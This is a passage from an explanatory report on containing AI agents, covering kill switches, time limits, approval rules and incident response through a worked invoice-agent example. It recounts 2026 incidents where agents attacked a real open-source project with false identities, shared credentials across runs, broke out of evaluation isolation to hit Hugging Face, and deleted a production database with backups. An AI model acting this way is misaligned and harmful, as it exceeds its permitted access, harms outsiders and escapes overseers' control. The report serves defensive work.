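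| Harmless sessions with at least one block | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| Blocked sessions that still reached a safe outcome | 91.7% | 64.6% |
| Harmless sessions in which it never approved an authorised call | 0% | 8.1% |

Of the 101 sessions behind the last figure, 100 failed. Feedback doesn't help much when the guard keeps blocking the one call the task needs. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses formally verified rules, reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5% across six areas of work, but the success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 60.2% to 24.3%.

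Limiting the tools before the session starts can avoid much of this conflict, and a company that does so will have fewer sessions to stop or redirect. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a classifier that checked for planted instructions kept attack success to 7.9% but reduced completion of harmless tasks from 67.1% to 42.1%. When a model selected the relevant tools in advance, attack success was 6.5% and agents completed 69.7% of harmless tasks.

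Some harms happen too fast for any review, which is an argument against the caution urged by Feldgoise and colleagues and by Check Point. An agent making 100 calls a second can make 180,000 in half an hour. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* reserves hard stops for faults where stopping the damage matters more than avoiding disruption. Some harms take only one call, such as sending a customer database to an outsider. Stopping the agent after that call is too late, so the gateway has to refuse the call.

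Check Point accepts the need for speed when an attacker has hijacked the agent, but a monitor often can't tell whether that has happened. An agent that tries to pay an unknown account may be following a planted instruction or making an honest mistake. The company should therefore choose the response according to the harm the action could do and how easily someone could reverse it. For the invoice agent, the responses might be:

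| Event | Immediate response | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| One draft is above the £5,000 ceiling | Refuse the call and give the reason | The agent continues with the next invoice |
| The agent tries three unregistered accounts | Pause the session | The clerk and a security reviewer examine it |
| The agent tries to change bank details | End the session | Security investigates before a new session starts |
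| Several copies try to change bank details | End those sessions and page the security team | Two people decide whether to stop every copy |

Under these rules, a false alarm about one draft delays the session by a few seconds, and only a much clearer sign of trouble ends the whole session.

### Who should hold the authority

Legislators are debating who could order an AI developer to shut down a system. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Companies face the same questions about their own agents. IT Brew asks who decides to shut down an agent that comes with purchased software, the vendor or the customer's chief information officer.

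The person with the authority to stop a session may not control the mechanism that stops it. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the owner of a shutdown mechanism isn't necessarily the developer or owner of the technology. In the invoice example, the IT department might run the gateway, another team might run the login system and an outside provider might run the model. The company should record who controls each one, how to reach them at night and how they will confirm that the stop worked.

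The clerk should be able to stop their own session at any time without giving a reason, since they may be the first to notice a wrong draft. An on-call security engineer should be able to stop any session without asking the team that owns the agent, which may be reluctant to lose the work. The finance manager is better placed to decide when the work can restart after an ordinary fault, because that depends on which payments are urgent. If the stop followed a suspected attack, the security team should also have to agree to the restart.

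These people need enough information to decide quickly. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring tools. About 90% of the IT leaders surveyed were confident of finding rogue agents, but only 26% expected to know within minutes how much those agents had affected. Someone who can't see what an agent has affected may stop too much or wait too long. An alert should therefore identify the session, its task, its recent actions, the reason for the alert and the other work that a stop would interrupt.

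A company might instead ask a person to approve actions throughout the session, but that can reduce how much work gets done. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), requiring a simulated user's confirmation was among the defences with the least harm. With GPT-5.6-luna, however, agents finished the task in only 26% of sessions with confirmation (7 of 27), compared with 40% without a defence (94 of 234). Human decisions are more useful when the company saves them for a few consequential cases.

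Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills" before agents get any access to systems, including drills with agents working as a team. A drill can also test the decision to stop a session, for example by sending the on-call engineer a realistic alert at three in the morning and timing how long they take to choose the right one.

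### Preventing misuse and requiring two people

Whoever controls the switch can also do harm with it. An employee could halt another team's agents during a dispute, and an attacker with a stolen login could shut down the company's payments on payday. Everyone except the security engineers should therefore be able to stop only the agents they are responsible for. The record of each stop should include who ordered it and why, and that person must not be able to edit the record.

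Some vendors already offer parts of this. TechRadar reports that CrowdStrike's switch logs every action. According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026), JetStream links each agent to an accountable owner, makes stops reversible and records who stopped the agent and why. These are the vendors' own descriptions, so a buyer should check whether an administrator can alter the logs.

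Even people with no login can misuse an automatic trigger. If suspicious text in an invoice makes the monitor end the session, any supplier can stop the payment run by sending such an invoice. It would be safer to set that invoice aside and let the agent continue, provided the agent hasn't acted on the text. The company can also limit how many sessions the monitor may end before a person has to investigate. In the example with 109 alarms a day, 300 alarms by noon would suggest either a large attack or a broken monitor. Further alarms could then pause sessions instead of ending them while someone finds out which.

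Requiring two people to approve a stop prevents some mistakes and abuse, but a five-minute wait for the second approval would let the invoice agent make 50 more calls. One person should be enough to stop a single session, because stopping one by mistake does little harm and is usually easy to repair. Two people should approve a stop that would halt many teams' work, such as blocking a model used across the company. The first person can stop the suspicious sessions immediately while waiting for the second to approve.

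The availability of approvers matters as much as their number. Suppose each of four managers answers within five minutes 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two particular managers will both answer in time 81% of the time, but at least two of the four will do so 99.6% of the time. The company should also decide in advance what happens when only one manager answers. For a severe and spreading attack, that manager should be able to proceed alone, with an automatic report to senior management.

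Restarting an agent after a suspected attack should also require approval from two people, including one who doesn't depend on the agent's work. The same rule should apply to raising a monitor's threshold, adding an exception or changing the list of people who can use the switch. These changes are rarely urgent, and a mistake in any of them could leave the company unprotected long after the incident.

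## What remains after a session is stopped

Ending a session prevents the agent from starting anything new but doesn't undo what it has already done. An opinion piece in Gulf News describes a hypothetical agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so somebody has to find out whether it is complete, pending or still possible to stop. Meanwhile, the operator's dashboard may show no activity, which makes it easy to assume the problem is over.

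| What remains | Example from an invoice session | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| In-flight actions | A draft that the accounting system has received but not yet confirmed | Ask the accounting system what happened |
| Completed changes | 40 drafts in the approval queue | Check each one and correct the wrong ones |
| Scheduled jobs | An email to a supplier set for Monday | Find the job and cancel it |
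| Live credentials | A token for the invoice store with 20 minutes left | Revoke the token |
| Notes and files | A note that supplier 212 has a new bank account | Keep it from later sessions until someone has checked it |

The average number of actions in progress is the rate at which the agent starts them multiplied by the time each one takes. If the invoice agent's calls take half a second and start six seconds apart, about one stop in 12 will interrupt a call. An agent that makes 100 calls a second, each taking two seconds, will have about 200 in progress whenever it is stopped.

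Scheduled jobs, credentials and notes that remain after a session is stopped can cause new harm. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends revoking the agent's access, then searching for newly authorised apps, published software packages, code changes, notes for other agents, and webhooks, which are automatic messages from one service to another. Agents in the AI Security Institute's tests also left artefacts.

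### A payment stopped halfway

Suppose the company extends the invoice agent's job. Once the clerk has approved a payment, the agent sends the instruction to the bank and then marks the invoice as paid. An operator stops the session just after the agent has sent £4,200 for invoice 1047, so the accounting system still lists the invoice as unpaid. It would do so whatever had happened at the bank:

| At the bank | Correct repair |
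|---|---|
| The instruction never arrived | Send it again |
| The payment is pending | Cancel it, or let it finish and mark the invoice as paid |
| The payment is complete | Mark the invoice as paid |
| The bank rejected it | Fix the cause, then send a new instruction |

If the payment is pending or complete, a clerk who trusts the accounting system will pay the supplier a second time, and so will a new session of the agent.

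A unique request identifier prevents duplicate payments. The gateway attaches one to the instruction before sending it, and the bank stores it with the result. If a second instruction arrives with the same identifier, the bank returns the first result and makes no new payment. The company can then resend the instruction without knowing what happened to the original.

The retry must carry the same identifier as the original instruction. The model might generate a new one when it retries, so the gateway should take the identifier from the clerk's approval. An invoice number would be less suitable, because the company might pay one invoice in two instalments. The bank also has to keep identifiers for longer than an investigation lasts. If it discards them after 24 hours and the company resends the instruction on the third day, the bank will pay again.

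The gateway can also make unfinished work easy to find by logging each call before sending it and logging the response when it arrives. After a stop, investigators can start with the calls that have no logged response.

### Staging, compensation and irreversible actions

A staged change is one that the agent prepares and the system applies later. The invoice agent's drafts are staged, since nothing leaves the company's account until a person approves them. In the extended job, the company could hold each approved payment in a queue before it goes to the bank, and a stop command could freeze the queue. To catch a bad payment, the company has to hold it for longer than detection, decision and stopping take combined. OpenAI's figures of up to 30 minutes for an alert, 30 for the review and 35 seconds for the stop add up to just over an hour. Every legitimate payment would be delayed by the same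 amount, which few suppliers would notice. The delay is consistent with *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which recommends "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by TinyFish, a company that sells web agents.

Once a change has taken effect, the company needs to offset it with a new action, called a compensating action, such as a refund or a correcting entry in the accounts. Compensating actions should usually run in the reverse order of the original actions. If the session added a supplier and then paid it, the company should recover the money before deleting the supplier's record, which holds details needed for the recovery.

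Correcting only the records the session changed, and only where they still hold the values it wrote, is safer than restoring a backup from before the session. Restoring the backup may be quicker, but it erases everyone else's work since then. If a clerk has edited a record since the session changed it, a person should decide what it should contain. Repairs can fail halfway too, so they need their own identifiers, and the stopped agent should have no part in them.

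Compensation can't undo every action. An honest supplier may return an overpayment, but a fraudster will probably have moved the money. If the agent has emailed confidential records to an outsider, the company can ask the outsider to delete them but can't make them secret again. Deleted data can be restored only while a copy survives. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an agent deleted an entire production database and its backups at PocketOS, Jeremy Crane's company, after running into mismatched credentials during a routine task. Crane said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

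Access to backups should require a credential that the agent never holds. If a call's effects could not be repaired, the gateway has to refuse the call or wait for a person's approval.

### Hard and gradual stops

A gradual (or soft) stop lets the current step finish, so the invoice agent would have marked invoice 1047 as paid, leaving nothing to repair. But if an attacker had hijacked the agent, the delay might have given it time to make another harmful call.

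Let p be the chance that the remaining calls are harmful and H the harm they would do. Let q be the chance that a hard stop leaves a change half-finished and C the cost of repairing it. A hard stop is the better choice when

pH > qC

| Situation | Expected harm from finishing the step | Expected cost of a hard stop | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspected hijacking of the invoice agent | 50% of £5,000 = £2,500 | 10% of £50 = £5 | Hard |
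| A move of customer records that has overrun its budget | 0.1% of £5,000 = £5 | 50% of £2,000 = £1,000 | Gradual |

The figures are invented, but the two situations differ so much that rough estimates are enough. A hard stop is right when someone may have hijacked the agent, when a monitor or other control has failed, or when the next call could do irreversible harm. A gradual stop suits planned maintenance, used-up budgets and ordinary faults in tasks whose steps depend on one another.

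To stop a session gradually, the gateway needs a predefined list of the calls that belong to each step. It must allow only the calls remaining in the current step and set a deadline. If the agent could decide what counted as the current step, it could keep working indefinitely.

The company can often avoid the choice by stopping the agent at once and leaving the cleanup to a simple program with fixed rules. The program reads the gateway's log, checks invoice 1047 with the bank and corrects the record, so no change stays half-finished for long.

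### The October 2026 incident guide

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a voluntary guide to handling such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. A recent executive order requires federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guide builds on NIST's general advice for cybersecurity incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025).

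National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the ten practices, which the agencies group into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and put in place technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitors and protect them from the agents. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit or shut down the unwanted activity. |
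| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information with the public. |

The guide centres on the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the means of human oversight. An action counts as instructed if an attacker prompted it. The definition therefore excludes an invoice agent that obeys text planted in an invoice, but could include one that finds its own way to bypass the payment rules. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) had already separated attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause.

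The distinction helps an AI developer investigate why its model misbehaved, but a company often can't tell at first whether an attacker was involved. Either way, it has to trace the same payments and revoke the same tokens. The Mitiga co-founder also objects that the guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, although about half of the incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. But the agencies note that the practices may apply to companies that deploy such agents.

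The agencies advise operators responding to an incident to shut down affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, revoke the credentials the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments and look for ways the agent could regain access. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for unintended activity. The invoice company should decide beforehand whether its agent keeps running when the monitor goes down.

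The advice on credentials in TechRadar's article covers only those "under the organization's control". If the agent has obtained access to a supplier's system, the supplier has to withdraw that access, so the company needs to tell the supplier quickly.

Replacing credentials can also take longer than expected, as CISA found when a security researcher discovered its cloud keys in a public code repository. No agent was involved. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that CISA's complex systems and links with partners slowed the replacement. CISA also lost time early on because it had no response plan for GitHub or cloud incidents and had to write one as it responded.

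### Preserving evidence

The order of the shutdown steps affects how much investigators can learn. Ending the process erases what it held in the machine's memory, and deleting the session can remove its history, as it does on Anthropic's managed service. The company should close the gateway to the agent and revoke its credentials, then save a copy of the machine's state, and only then shut the machine down. If the agent is still doing damage locally, the company has to stop that first.

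The agencies recommend preserving model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), versions of the model saved during training, the agent's environment, sandbox and network logs, and rejected tool calls, as far as the investigation needs them. A company that rents its model can't copy the weights, but it can record the model's version and settings. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* has a more suitable list for such a company: the prompt and context, the available tools, a log of actions and decisions, a record of who delegated authority to the agent, its outputs and where they went, and a copy of the configuration.

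Rejected calls are easy to overlook because they change nothing. In the invoice session, though, a rejected attempt to edit bank details could show which invoice contained the planted text and when the agent read it.

Good records matter more for agents than for most software, because investigators may not be able to reproduce the fault. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's workshop noted that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. The agent's own explanation can't replace records. The agencies want people to verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family. Bank and accounting system logs provide evidence that the agent didn't write.

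Those logs may be gone by the time anyone looks for them. TechRadar's article gives 90 days as a typical retention period and compares it with three recent delays. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. With 90-day retention, Australia would have had six days left to save its records, and the three companies' records would already have been deleted. Longer retention may conflict with privacy rules, so National Law Review suggests resolving any conflict before an incident.

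### Confirming containment and restarting

Finding the cause can take weeks, according to slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies. The firm advises preparing a short-term containment plan for that period before deploying any AI system. Under such a plan, the clerk could process urgent invoices by hand while everything else waited.

The company also needs to know how far the incident has spread. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may suspend far more than necessary if they can't see an incident's scope. Giving each session its own identifier helps prevent this.

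To confirm containment, the company should check that no service has accepted a call from the session since the stop, that no scheduled job or sub-agent remains, and that every credential has been revoked or has expired. NIST's workshop participants pointed out that isolating one machine may not be enough. The agencies also suggest "canaries", decoys that reveal an agent operating outside its permitted area, such as an unused password that raises an alarm when anyone tries it.

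Before agents resume work, the agencies advise operators to:

- rebuild from verified versions of the model, harness, software images and tool settings
- fix or report any weakness the agent exploited
- test the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanism
- check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions
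- record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* describes the same precaution.

Even after all this, the same task under the same policy may go wrong again. The invoice with the planted text may still be in this week's folder, and if the policy allowed the harmful call last time, it will allow it again. The agent's notes may also contain the false bank account. NHIMG, a group focused on software and machine identities, warns that long-lived memory can retain material that an attacker altered before the incident, and that restoring only the main agent can leave its sub-agents inconsistent with it. If the invoice agent returns to Friday morning's state while the currency agent keeps Friday afternoon's, their records of which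 invoices have already been converted may differ.

The company should therefore remove the suspect invoice, start with empty notes and give the new session its own credentials. Before that session starts, the company should also resolve every uncertain payment, because the session will treat an unpaid invoice as work to do.

A successful trial run is weak evidence that the fault has gone. If the fault appears in one run in 20, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten runs in a row will pass without it. The company would need 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Replaying the recorded calls tests the gateway more directly, but the agent may choose different calls next time, so the replay should include variations, such as another supplier's account, a smaller amount or the same payments in a different order.

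## The three controls together, tested on the incidents of July 2026

A company that runs all three controls on a session can work out how many more calls the agent can make after something goes wrong. The time limit ends the session once the remaining time, L, has passed. The kill switch ends it after the detection delay d, the decision delay e and the stop delay s. The session ends at whichever moment comes first, so an agent that makes r calls per second can make at most

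N = r × min(L, d + e + s)

Suppose the invoice agent starts drafting false payments at minute 5. A monitor takes eight minutes to detect them, the on-call engineer takes two to decide, and the stop takes 35 seconds, the maximum for OpenAI's Control Room. The agent could make about 106 calls in those 635 seconds, compared with 250 if only the time limit stopped it.

The kill switch reduces the number of calls only if the fault starts in the first 19 minutes and 25 seconds of the session, more than 10 minutes and 35 seconds before the end. After that, the time limit ends the session sooner than the kill switch would. If a fault is equally likely to start at any moment, the agent makes an average of 150 further calls with the time limit alone and about 87 with both controls.

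These figures assume that the monitor notices the fault. If it doesn't, the agent keeps its access until the time limit. For a fault at minute 5, a monitor that caught 90% of cases would reduce the average to about 120 calls, and one that caught half would reduce it to 178. The maximum is 250 calls in both cases, because of the time limit, so the company should use that figure when it decides how much harm it could accept.

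### What the policy adds

The policy determines how much harm those calls can do. If h is the most harm that one permitted call can do, and B is the most that the policy still allows the session in total, then

harm ≤ min(N × h, B)

By minute 5 the invoice agent has made 50 calls and finished 16 of the week's 80 invoices. The policy allows one draft per invoice, so 64 drafts remain, worth at most £320,000.

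| Controls in force | Most calls after minute 5 | Most that new drafts could total |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 ceiling and time limit | 250 | £1.25 million |
| £5,000 ceiling, time limit and kill switch | 106 | £530,000 |
| Full policy and time limit | 250 | £320,000 |
| Full policy, time limit and kill switch | 106 | £320,000 |

With the full policy in place, the kill switch doesn't lower the maximum. An agent that only drafted payments would use up the 64 remaining invoices in 6 minutes and 24 seconds, well before the kill switch stopped it. The kill switch would save money in this worst case only if the monitor detected the fault in less than four minutes.

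The true harm can still exceed the bound for several reasons:

- The agent may speed up or send several calls together, unless the gateway enforces the rate.
- Other sessions may have the same fault. Ten copies of the invoice agent could make about 1,060 calls before the stop.
- A call may have effects that continue after the session, such as a scheduled job or a note that misleads the next agent.
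- Calls that bypass the gateway escape the policy, and perhaps the stop command too.
- Some harm has no fixed size per call. One email can disclose a single address or a whole customer database.

The detection delay is also hard to estimate. A company can measure it only for faults it eventually found, and those are probably the easiest to notice. Two incidents in July 2026 show how long the delay can be, and that an early alert doesn't guarantee an early stop.

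### The AI Security Institute's incident

In late July, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated company network in which agents attempt an attack, for example by finding a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models on the two ranges in 122 total runs.

In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Seventeen came from nine of the 43 runs of Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, and two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI hasn't established that the two models faced the same conditions, so the difference may not reflect the models alone.

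Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, using false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The Hacker News reports that the agent kept trying for 34 hours. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), it targeted two software developers who had no connection to the test, but whom it had linked to the exercise through chance matches in names.

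On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code and declared a security incident. Within about an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it credits much of that to people outside the institute. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

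More than two days passed between the first unsanctioned action and the alert. Deciding on the stop and carrying it out then took about an hour in total, so even an instant kill switch could have shortened the incident by only that hour.

AISI's own choices made the behaviour possible. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It made both choices to measure what the models could do at their most capable. No agent had to break out of its sandbox, and AISI found no attempt to do so.

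In several runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" solutions. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outside people alone, because it hadn't previously been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

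Work also passed from one run to another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used this material. iTnews reports that the agent had deliberately published its login details for other agents.

### What each control might have changed

AISI didn't rerun the evaluation with different controls, so the effect each one would have had is a matter of inference.

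**An intent policy would probably have made the most difference.** The agents needed the internet to download tools. A policy that let them download from approved sources, but not open accounts, post messages or send files, would have blocked most of the reported behaviour at the first attempt and kept agents from leaving public messages for one another. Its list of permitted destinations would have had to come from AISI's own rules, because a program that derived the list from the faulty prompt could have repeated the mistake.

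A policy that relied on the agent's stated purpose would have been much weaker. AISI examined the agent's reasoning in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The model agreed when asked that the attack would do harm, but attacked when allowed to continue, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, and the model justified its actions by concluding that the target was simulated.

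Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026: *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The replays began partway through a run that had already gone badly, so the 83% isn't an estimate of how often the model attacks across whole tests. It does suggest that a warning in the prompt would have had little effect by that point. An enforcement point that refused the call would not have depended on whether the model believed its target was real.

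**A time limit would have shortened the longest run but might not have ended the effort.** With an eight-hour limit, the agent that persisted for 34 hours would have lost its access 26 hours sooner, but another run could have picked up the accounts and instructions it left behind. To limit the whole effort, AISI would have needed a time limit shared by all the runs on one challenge, or a way to stop material passing between them.

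A limit strict enough to prevent trouble could also have hidden the abilities the evaluation was meant to measure. AISI found that agents solve the hardest cyber tasks only with large token budgets.

**The kill switch worked once somebody used it.** AISI lacked an earlier trigger. If a monitor designed for the evaluation had raised an alarm 30 minutes after the long effort began, and containment had still taken an hour, the agent would have had an hour and a half instead of 34 hours. It might still have contacted the maintainer, because sending one message takes only a moment. Accounts and files also remained on public services after the runs stopped, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove them.

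### What AISI changed afterwards

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says the institute has made all three, with support from the NCSC.

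| Change | What AISI set out to do | Related control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Set detailed network rules for each range, and require a reason for any access | Intent policy |
| Monitoring | Flag or block actions outside the task while the evaluation runs | Intent policy and the trigger for a stop |
| Evaluation design | Limit in advance what an agent could do outside its task, and check that the intended solution works | The declared task behind the policy |

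AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk for the cyber ranges, though it already used detailed network rules in all its other evaluations. It says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The new requirement to justify access addresses this, because somebody has to decide again for each evaluation.

None of the three promises concerns how long a session lasts. That is reasonable if the network rules hold, since an agent confined to the range can work for days without reaching anyone outside it. If the rules fail, a long session gives the agent more time to exploit the gap, and AISI would depend on its monitors to notice.

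AISI described the changes as a first phase and said it could resume most of its evaluations, which leaves some on hold. By August it had also started auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and was discussing an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. iTnews reported then that AISI had scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts.

Newer models will test the changes further. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out broadly similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic has said that its own internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately. That may be true, but Anthropic made this judgement after the attack, when it already knew the details.

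### Many sessions acting together

Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal cybersecurity evaluations. Unlike AISI's agents, which used internet access they already had, OpenAI's got past controls that should have isolated them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. An internal research model was mainly responsible. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's description of it as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work".

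Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). They were trying to find a way past the evaluation.

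Per-session limits do little against such a group. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion. If the 700 attacking agents took these actions, they averaged about 25 recorded actions each there. The invoice agent's limit of 300 calls per session would not have interfered with that part of the attack. A limit on the combined traffic from all sessions to one outside organisation would have been more useful.

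The bound has to include the number of sessions, k:

N = k × r × min(L, d + e + s)

If 1,200 agents each worked at the invoice agent's pace, they could make about 127,000 calls during delays of 635 seconds. This assumes that one command can stop them all. An operator who stopped one agent a minute would need 20 hours, and the agents still running could read what the stopped ones had posted. The company therefore has to stop the whole evaluation at once and close the channel that the agents share.

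A large number of attacking sessions can also help the defender. If a monitor had a 1% chance of noticing each of 700 sessions, independently of the others, it would have a 99.9% chance of noticing at least one. In practice the chances are not independent, because a monitor that misses one attack tends to miss similar ones. Even so, a single alarm can be enough to stop many sessions if the people who receive it look for related sessions and stop those too.

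A security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, ten days before the period that METR examined, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced the activity to agents using the message board, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A faster kill switch would not have changed that decision. The evaluations did halt at some point, because CyberScoop reports that OpenAI resumed them on 7 July, before the attack on Hugging Face.

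The decision was harder at the time than it looks now. Alderson, in *AI safety vs security*, points out that false alarms are among the hardest problems in information security, and probably much harder with systems as unpredictable as agents. He also quotes OpenAI acknowledging that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. OpenAI has since made pausing the default through its 30-minute rule.

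Outsiders have less evidence about the June decision than about the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the independent investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Information about what happened on 27 June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), safeguards the company already uses in production would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, the problem was where OpenAI applied its controls. The company plans to apply network and access restrictions across all research, confine running code more tightly, increase monitoring and centralise its incident response.

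### When the controls share a weakness

The 1,200 agents ran in separate sandboxes but communicated through infrastructure that the sandboxes shared. The three controls on a session can also share infrastructure. If they all depend on the same gateway, identity system or register of agents, they can all fail together.

Suppose each control fails in one session out of 20, for unrelated reasons. All three would then fail together in one session out of 8,000. Now suppose they all run through a gateway that an agent can bypass in one session out of 100. The chance that all three fail rises to roughly one in 99, about 80 times higher, even though each control works as well as before whenever the gateway is in use.

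SC Media recounts that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI reached real systems from third-party test environments in 2026. Irregular, which runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers, supplied test environments to its customers. In OpenAI's case, the model had been told that it had no internet access, but the environment provided it. The name of a fictional target also matched a real website, which the model then attacked. Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all traced back to one underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems the company found to internet access controls.

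Each customer could have reviewed its own model and contract carefully and still had the same failure, because the fault was in a part they shared. The failure was also hard to see from the outside. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three cases where its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

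The company with the invoice agent can reduce this risk by enforcing the controls in different places. The gateway can apply the policy while the host machine enforces the session's time limit, and a stop command can go to both.

| What goes wrong | If all three controls depend on the gateway | If the controls are in separate places |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds a route around the gateway | The policy, the time limit and the stop all fail on that route | The host still ends the session at 30 minutes, and the operator can shut the machine down earlier |
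| The identity system confuses two sessions | The gateway applies the wrong policy and clock, and a stop ends the wrong session | The host's clock still works because it follows the machine, whatever name the session has |
| The register doesn't list the agent | The agent has no policy or time limit, and the operator has nothing to select | The host applies a default time limit to every machine, listed or not |
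| An attacker takes over an administrator's account | The attacker can widen the policy, extend the session and cancel the stop | The attacker can change one control, if each has different administrators |

Separating the controls doesn't help if they still need the same login system or receive the same faulty update. The company can look for shared dependencies by switching off one component at a time in a test session and checking which controls still work. If turning off the login system disables both the gateway's stop and the host's shutdown, the operator in effect has only one way to stop the session.

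It also helps to record which version of each component every session used. SC Media recommends this for evaluations, where a customer may learn months later that the test environment had a fault. If the company discovers that a gateway version let some calls through unchecked, it could use the record to review only the invoice runs that used that version, rather than all of them.

Separating the controls means that outages interrupt more work. If a session needs three components, each independently unavailable 1% of the time, and the system fails closed, about 3% of sessions will be blocked. With a single shared gateway, the figure would be 1%. For payments, the extra delays are probably worth it. A company running low-risk agents might accept the shared gateway and concentrate on testing it thoroughly.

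### Narrow permissions or kill switches

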